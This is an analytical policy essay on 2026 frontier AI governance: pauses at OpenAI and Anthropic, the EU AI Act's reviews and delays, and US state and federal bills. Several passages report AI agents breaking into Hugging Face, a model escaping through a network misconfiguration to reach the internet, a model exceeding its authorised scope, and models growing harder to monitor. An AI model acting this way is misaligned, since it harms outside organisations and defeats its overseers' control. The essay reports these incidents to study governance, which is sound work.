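OpenAI stopped or held back training several times in 2026. The first pause followed a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back the largest run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and the early evidence about Astra.

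These pauses were mostly a management decision. OpenAI had not yet declared any model Critical, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was not Astra. The thresholds are based on what a model can do, while the break-in showed that OpenAI could not reliably contain the models it had. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023.

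The second halt began after 20 September, when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November policy statement. The company has since built a system that can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

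This halt is more closely connected to the written rule. By then, OpenAI had declared Astra Critical, and a model at that level needs safeguards during development. If the model that escaped was also at that level, its escape suggests those safeguards had failed. But the rule did not require a halt after an escape or set how long one should last.

The same applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned October release OpenAI shelved. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A Critical model without adequate protection against unauthorised actions would fail the framework's test for release, so the rule may well have required the decision. OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, instead describes the decision as part of pacing its work to meet safety standards.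 OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model only weeks earlier, so GPT-6.1's problems also show that a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next.

On 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it is working on a framework for this but cannot yet make the evidence as rigorous as it is in aviation or nuclear power.

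### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's most important decision of 2026 under its new policy concerned AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans by then to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

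In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached this point. It let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, check the claim for about 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On a simple calculation, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times that of a year earlier, just short of double. Given the wide range, Anthropic could have been well short of the threshold or already some way past it.

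METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It also said that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

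Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on 2 November, warned investors that the company might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the 9 and 10 November statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

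A threshold that counts expected progress is better in one respect than the lagging capital triggers for banks. But if METR's suspicion about July is right, Anthropic was still about four months late. Outsiders also cannot easily check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other companies speed up.

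Crossing the threshold called for more monitoring, stronger security and more testing, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, but not for a pause. On 30 November, though, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

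Anthropic raised the safety standards it requires before training its next generation of models and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Much of that work is on security and monitoring, so the delay to January may also have helped the company do what its threshold required. Amodei called the delay a significant concession, because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory, but its own managers will judge whether the progress is sufficient.

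### What the rules required and what managers chose

| Decision in 2026 | What the written rule required | What managers decided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer training pauses | No pause, since OpenAI had not yet declared a model Critical | Whether to pause, which runs and for how long |
| OpenAI's safeguards for Astra | Adequate safeguards during development and before release | When to declare Astra Critical, and what was adequate |
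| OpenAI's 11-day halt in September | Possibly a stop, if the model involved was Critical | The scope and length of the halt |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably no release without better safeguards, if the model was Critical | Whether to shelve the model or keep working towards an October release |
| Anthropic's declaration on AI research | Stronger security and monitoring | When to declare the threshold met |
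| Anthropic's six-week delay | No delay | The whole decision |

The companies therefore did more than their rules clearly required, which counts against the view that they ignore safety whenever it is expensive. But several of the pauses followed serious incidents, and all of them came while the public was paying attention. The regulatory cycle would lead us to expect caution at such times. A year without incidents and with a rival ahead would be a harder test, because managers could drop a voluntary pause as easily as they had adopted it.

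### Proposals for shared limits

Both companies now want rules that would also bind their competitors. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed laws that would let regulators block the training or release of models whose risks they judged unacceptable. A few hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on capability limits. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

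OpenAI suggests basing the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. Like the credit-to-GDP gap, perplexity is a single, imperfect number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

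Outside evaluators could help with that. In November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations, including METR, extensive access to its models and data, partly to meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). They can report what they find, but the agreement does not let them stop a training run. Altman and Brockman's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

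## Review and delay in the EU AI Act

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their own commitments, but neither can change the EU AI Act. The Act became law in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or performs a safety function in a medical device, must meet requirements such as those on data quality and risk management. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, must document their models. Providers of the most advanced of these models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

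The Act has no general expiry date, so it stays in force unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, repeal it. To keep the Act up to date, they required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to review it regularly and allowed the Commission to change certain details itself.

### Changing the compute threshold

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3*. A fixed threshold can go out of date in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross it, much as banks that only grew with the economy crossed Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold. But better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If these methods halved the computing needed each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations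 today could be matched after three years by one trained with an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10^24, which is well below the threshold.

The Commission can correct the number through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without the full legislative procedure. It received this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The current conditions are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus:

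- The Commission must report on the power by about 1 November 2028.
- The power renews itself for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this by about 1 May 2029.
- Either of them can revoke the power at any time.
- A new threshold takes effect only if neither objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more.

This looks like a sunset clause with the default reversed, since the power continues if nobody acts. Parliament or the Council as a whole would have to decide to end it, so a single opponent could not do so the way Rand Paul ended the chemical security programme. Even if the power ended, the threshold would stay where it was, and only a new law could change it.

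The Commission can raise the threshold as easily as lower it, and it doesn't need a new law to do so, as Congress did to raise its threshold for banks. This is a weakness because, in a quiet period, the Commission could free several developers from the strictest duties unless Parliament or the Council objected.

### What the reviews must cover

Article 112 of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, sets the timetable for reviews. The Omnibus left that timetable unchanged.

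| Due | What the Commission must examine | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | The list of high-risk uses and the list of banned practices | The Commission can change the high-risk uses itself, but a change to the bans needs a new law |
| By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add new areas of high-risk use or more transparency duties, and how to improve supervision | A proposal for a new law |
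| By 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has enough powers and resources | A stronger AI Office |
| By 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether enforcement needs a separate EU agency | A proposal to amend the Act, "where appropriate" |
| By 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked in the first years | A proposal on enforcement or an agency, "where appropriate" |

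Two narrower reviews, also due by August 2028, cover voluntary codes of conduct and standards for energy-efficient models. In the main 2028 review, the Commission must pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines that member states have imposed and the progress of technical standards.

None of these reviews deals specifically with the compute threshold or the safety duties for the most advanced models. The yearly review covers other parts of the Act, so those duties may not be reviewed until the general review of 2029. The yearly review would also end when the Commission's power to make delegated acts ends.

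The Clean Air Act lets anyone sue EPA for missing a review deadline, but Article 112 gives outsiders no such right.

### The first yearly review

The Commission has to assess the two lists "once a year following the entry into force" of the Act, which suggests that the first assessment was due by August 2025. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) went to Parliament and the Council on 20 May 2026. Its evidence was older, because officials had consulted member states and the public in the spring and summer of 2025 and reviewed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. The incidents came from a database that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compiles mainly from press reports.

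Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved a closer look. The Commission found one gap in the bans, which did not cover AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of adults who have not consented. It left the other concerns, including AI companions, financial fraud and political disinformation, for monitoring or future guidelines. One member state had suggested banning systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the risk, but promised to monitor it as well.

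Parliament and the Council had already agreed on 7 May to close the gap by banning such systems, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes. The first yearly review therefore probably changed very little. There was little to review. Most member states saw no need to amend the bans, partly because nobody was enforcing them yet, and thought it too early to revise high-risk duties that had not begun.

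### Schrepel's criticism and remedies

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, compared eight EU digital laws against 14 criteria of adaptability in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025). He concluded that the laws collect information about how they are working but lack the means to respond to it. He thinks the AI Act's yearly and four-yearly reviews are far too slow for a technology whose capabilities can change in weeks. He also objects that only the Commission can start a revision, and that Article 112 says the Commission "may" rather than "shall" propose one.

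Schrepel is wrong about the wording of Article 112(10), which says the Commission "shall, if necessary," submit proposals. This matters less than it seems to, because the Commission decides what is necessary. Article 7(3) also lets the Commission remove a high-risk use that no longer poses a high risk, as long as overall protection does not fall, though Schrepel writes that it can only add such uses.

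Schrepel would keep basic principles in the main law and allow quicker changes to technical details such as compute limits. The Commission can already change the compute threshold this way. Schrepel would also have regulators monitor AI systems continuously through machine-readable data. That would have helped the Commission in 2026, when its main evidence of harm was a year-old collection of press reports.

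His other two remedies are to let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups start a review once a set threshold is crossed, and to have a body coordinate changes across related laws, such as those on data protection and competition. Letting outsiders start a review is probably his most useful idea, because lawsuits by outsiders made EPA finish its late reviews. But the triggers for weak banks show how hard it is to find a measure that changes before the damage is done, and starting a review does not determine its outcome.

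The Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to signature, although Schrepel assumes that amending EU laws takes years. It mainly postponed duties. Quick amendment helps whoever wants a change at the time, including people who want weaker rules. Schrepel also argues that some rules must end so that the system can adapt. As with a sunset clause, this could leave a gap if nobody replaces those rules.

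### Postponing the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and a year later to systems built into products that have their own safety laws. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, before the duties had applied to anyone.

The Commission asked for the delay in November 2025, in a package meant to simplify EU law. The European Parliament and Council mention consultations with "stakeholders" but do not name them. Their two main reasons for the delay are that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. Parliament and the Council feared that starting on time would raise costs significantly. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards, also says the delay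 was partly meant to give companies the standards and guidelines before the duties began.

Late standards are a real problem, because a company could spend a lot on meeting a vague requirement and then find that the standard specifies something else. The lateness of the national authorities is a less convincing reason for delay. Member states were responsible for setting up those authorities, and their governments sit in the Council, which approved a delay that their own lateness had helped to justify.

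The Commission had proposed a flexible start date. The stand-alone duties would have begun six months after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council instead fixed the start at 2 December 2027. This gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed, but removed the Commission's discretion over the start.

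If lawmakers had not agreed in time, the duties would have started on 2 August 2026 without the standards. People who wanted the delay therefore had to win votes for it, unlike Rand Paul, who only had to block a vote. A dispute over the list of product-safety laws held up a deal expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council did so on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, only six days before the deadline.

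The Omnibus also loosened some duties permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures to support this. The Commission must identify where product-safety laws already give equivalent protection, so that it can limit the overlapping AI duties, but only if overall protection does not fall. AI in machinery will come under the machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements.

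The delay may have a lasting effect because systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies in 2030 without meeting the duties, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to meet them from the start. Postponing the duties by 16 months gives companies 16 more months to launch exempt products. The exemption is limited, because companies often update software and a significant design change ends it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

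In exchange, lawmakers kept the main high-risk requirements and added other protections. The new bans on AI-made sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026. The AI Office gained sole authority over most AI systems made by the same company or group as their underlying general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect a company's premises, order access to its systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources", though this does not bind the annual budget.

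Delay is a common way for rules to erode. Coffee would probably see the Commission's proposed postponement as the start of a retreat, and Romano would probably see it as a sign that legislators had set an unworkable timetable. The late standards support Romano's view. But the Commission proposed the postponement only 15 months after the Act became law, and Coffee had observed that the EU was much slower than the United States to undo its financial rules.

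The next deadline could also slip. Parliament and the Council wrote that the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time, "to avoid further delays". If it doesn't, companies can repeat the argument that worked in 2026.

### Enforcing the rules for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, as scheduled. That week Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the Act a "clear, risk-based and durable framework", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

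These rules probably escaped the delay because they were easier to start. The AI Office already existed, so the Commission did not have to wait for 27 governments to appoint authorities. Developers also had a voluntary code of practice to show them how to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The July attack on Hugging Face cannot explain why the rules escaped the delay, because Parliament and the Council had approved the Omnibus before it happened.

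Under its new powers, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It first used them in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* but on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

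In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Enforcement starts with requests for information, and a company that gives misleading answers can be fined. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. In November, three advocacy groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to take the remaining steps if necessary, up to fines and removing a model from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing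 use and test results.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group behind a similar appeal in July, had earlier told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the pattern for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few most capable developers without waiting for a major incident. An AI Office that asks questions for years and never acts on the answers would be an example of disuse.

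Pressure to go easy on developers also comes from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Most of the leading developers are American, so any large fine under the AI Act could provoke the same reaction.

The time limit for fines on AI systems gives the AI Office some protection against a period of political pressure. The office has five years to act from the day an infringement ends. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft Commission rules would restart this period whenever the office takes one of six investigative steps, with a maximum of ten years. A later Commission could then still fine a company for conduct that an earlier one had investigated but not punished.

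### The AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI. In November 2026, the Commission had a special envoy for industrial AI and was preparing a strategy to encourage its use. That month, the AI Office briefed an advisory forum on both its enforcement and its "innovation work". The Omnibus lets the office set up a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can develop and test systems under supervision before selling them. One aim is to help companies reach the market faster. The Act aims to encourage the use of AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

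This dual mandate is weaker than the old offshore drilling regulator's. The AI Office collects no royalties, and its fines on AI systems go into the general EU budget. Promoting European AI also gives it little reason to favour the developers of the most advanced models, because most of those developers are American. It might be more tempted to be lenient with Mistral, a French company, or to avoid a dispute that could make American models harder for European companies to use.

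In the Omnibus, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which affect many European companies, but kept the timetable for general-purpose models, which mainly affects American ones. This fits a conflict of interest but is weak evidence of one, because the standards for the high-risk duties were late, which also explains the choice.

The more immediate concern is that the same leadership oversees both enforcing the Act and promoting AI. Virkkunen is responsible for technological sovereignty as well as for the Act. Without outside approval, the Commission could decide not to pursue a large fine that would damage trade relations or an industrial strategy. The 60 independent scientists on its new panel advise on enforcement but do not decide cases.

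The Act requires the Commission to consider by August 2028 whether to strengthen the AI Office within the Commission, and by August 2029 and again by 2031 whether to propose a separate EU agency. A stronger office could come sooner and would make it easier to check what developers declare, but it would have the same leadership.

A separate agency would put some distance between safety decisions and industrial policy. If it had its own founding law, the Commission could not merge it back by an internal decision, the way Burgum merged the offshore bureaus. But as the NRC's experience shows, an agency can keep its legal form and still lose much of its independence through budgets and political direction. A split would also create new work, because the AI Office now coordinates with the Commission staff who enforce the EU's law on large online platforms, and a separate agency would have to do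 this from outside the Commission.

The Commission will write all three reports, so it will evaluate its own office and then decide whether to propose giving up some of its powers. The Act doesn't require the independent expert review that McDonnell suggested. If the Commission recommended an agency in 2029, Parliament and the Council would have to pass a law to create it, so a separate agency is unlikely to be working before the 2030s.

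## Frontier AI rules in the United States

Unlike the EU AI Act, the first US federal rules for frontier AI were based on an executive order that the next president could cancel on his own, and they lasted less than 15 months.

### What an executive order could not secure

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote or a public comment period, or to show that the risks had changed.

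The Commerce Department had also set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. The institute outlasted Biden's order, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission. Congress had no part in either decision, just as it had none in the reorganisations of the offshore drilling regulator.

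The institute's mission was to advance the science of AI safety and spread good safety practice. It was concerned with public safety and individual rights as well as national security. The centre concentrates on demonstrable security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on weaknesses in foreign models. It is also the industry's main government contact for testing, and is supposed to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. This resembles a dual mandate, but a mild one, since the centre cannot order companies to do anything. Like the institute, it has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers.

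The centre still has no founding law. A House draft from June 2026 would provide one and authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Until Congress passes such a law, a Commerce Secretary can redirect the centre as easily as Lutnick did. A few days before the draft appeared, Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). His successor could revoke that order just as easily.

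### Incidents, an accord and an election

Lawmakers are now acting in a period of alarm. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. Both companies held back some of their work. On 29 September six technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relies largely on internal and outside auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according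 to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

If the regulatory cycle holds, strict laws can pass now. Some of the proposals contain protections against a later quiet period, and some contain provisions that would make the rules easier to weaken.

### The state laws

States began regulating frontier AI before Congress did. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They can change the framework but must publish their reasons within 30 days of a significant change. Starting in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, though only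 the legislature can change them.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 shortly before the House draft appeared in June. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the Illinois bill as similar to the New York and California laws.

The table compares these laws with the voluntary accord and the main federal proposals.

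| Measure | Legal basis | Expiry | Triggers | Reviews and audits | Promotion duties | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws (SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315) | State statutes | None in California or New York | Developers report serious incidents | Developers review their own frameworks yearly in California and New York | California plans a public computing cluster, under a different agency from the one that receives incident reports | None in other states |
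| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Companies can leave | None binding | Internal and external auditors | None | None |
| Great American AI Act | Draft of a federal statute | Freeze on state laws ends after three years | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Licensed auditors check large developers | The centre that licenses the auditors also has promotional tasks today | Blocks laws aimed at AI development |
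| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | None, but emergency orders lapse | Incident reports within 72 hours; verifiers refer imminent catastrophic risks | Rules yearly, thresholds every two years, audits yearly, wider assessments every six months | None in the bill, but the Commerce Secretary is in charge | Blocks developers' duties in three areas |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Federal bill | Pause ends once a federal agency exists | Stated capabilities bar a model's release | Would depend on the agency | The agency's task would be to protect the public | None announced |
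| Cantwell's framework | Policy outline, not a bill | None announced | Developers report serious failures | Continuous testing, and audits before release | Partnerships with industry on defensive AI | None announced |

### A three-year freeze on state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a draft for public comment. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. Trahan wrote that she joined because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

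DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the two sponsors as arguing that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". This is a sensible view, since Dodd-Frank was weakened and the 2023 executive order was revoked after a change of government. But support from both parties did not save the chemical security programme.

The draft would create federal duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. In return, section 121 would override state and local laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. States could still apply general laws and regulate how people use AI. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), Trahan's office named a California law on publishing summaries of training data among those the draft would displace, and said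 that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal.

The freeze would end three years after the draft became law, while the audit duties would stay. This reverses the usual danger of a sunset clause, because the expiring provision limits regulation. If Congress did nothing, states would regain their powers, so companies would have to win a vote to keep the freeze.

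The timing is a problem because states would be unable to act in the three years after the incidents, when their voters care most, and would regain their powers when interest may have faded. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, objects because the technology changes too fast. He told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was among 203 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress in June to oppose the freeze. *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (Axios, 2026) reported that 104 of them were Democrats and 98 were Republicans.

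### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill that they had developed from the same draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no expiry date. Its duties increase with a developer's size, measured over the previous three years:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
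- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending must also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's protections are good enough.

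Under their own commitments, companies judge whether their own safeguards are adequate, a weakness the verifiers would address. A verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report it. Because companies would pay the verifiers, as they pay financial auditors, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly GAO report on whether the verifiers are independent.

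Several provisions could weaken the act without a new law. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the size thresholds every two years but could only raise them. Raising the dollar amounts for inflation is reasonable, but better training methods can leave the computing threshold too high. The Under Secretary would have to take such advances into account but, unlike the European Commission, could not lower the threshold.

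Verification could also start late. The largest developers must hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one able to take on the work. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, that year would never begin. Licensing rules are due within 180 days of the act becoming law, but regulators missed many such deadlines under Dodd-Frank.

Verifiers must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This gives developers more room to argue than EPA's health test gives polluters, particularly in quiet years. Weighing benefits is still defensible, because a rule that ignored them could block useful models over very small risks.

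The Commerce Secretary would appoint and supervise the Under Secretary, and the bill does not require Senate confirmation or a fixed term. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a legal bar on dismissing her would probably fail anyway. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business. It also licenses exports of AI chips, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties criticised the administration that month for how it had policed sales to China.

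The act's best protection against lax enforcement is that state attorneys general could sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. States could therefore enforce the act even if the federal attorney general lost interest. The federal attorney general could put a state's case on hold by suing over the same violations, but the state could continue if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding it.

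### Emergency orders that lapse

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only certain causes, such as help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and a model's escape from control.

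Suppose that the Secretary served a provisional order on a developer on 1 March:

1. The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
2. If it asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April, and would carry the burden of justifying the order.
3. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final order.
4. A final order issued on 10 April would last 90 days, until 9 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new written finding each time.

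The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to prison.

The time limits make sense for a power this strong because they prevent a frightened official from closing a company indefinitely. But they also mean that if a model remained dangerous for two years, the Secretary would have to renew the order about eight times to keep it in force, and a successor could let it lapse by doing nothing. A safer version might keep the time limits for provisional orders but leave a final order in force until the developer showed that it had fixed the problem. The bill already requires the Secretary to cancel an order once the risk has passed, and lets developers apply for cancellation.

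The power is also discretionary. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary only has to consider an order. This is closer to the guided discretion of the countercyclical buffer than to the triggers for weak banks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary by a non-lawyer, points out that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve no harm, while the power to act is reserved for large events. The developer would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control, but the break-in would have justified an emergency order only if the Secretary thought something far worse was imminent.

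The bill would make these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give companies a predictable procedure. LawAI argues that the government would otherwise use legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. But if a Secretary refused to act, no other federal official could restrict the model because of that risk.

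### A pause until an agency exists

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and ban the release of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Models in 2026 already did some of these things, so the exact wording would matter a great deal.

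The pause would reverse the default in the chemical security law. People who wanted AI development to continue would need Congress to create an agency, and a single senator could slow that down. Companies would have a strong reason to support an agency, even a weak one, because any agency that met the bill's terms would end the pause.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline of a milder plan on 7 October but has not yet published a bill. NIST would write safety standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk. Continuous testing would suit a technology that changes between reviews. The plan would give NIST a regulatory role it does not have now, so its effect would depend heavily on which agency could stop a release.

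### How preemption could end several rules at once

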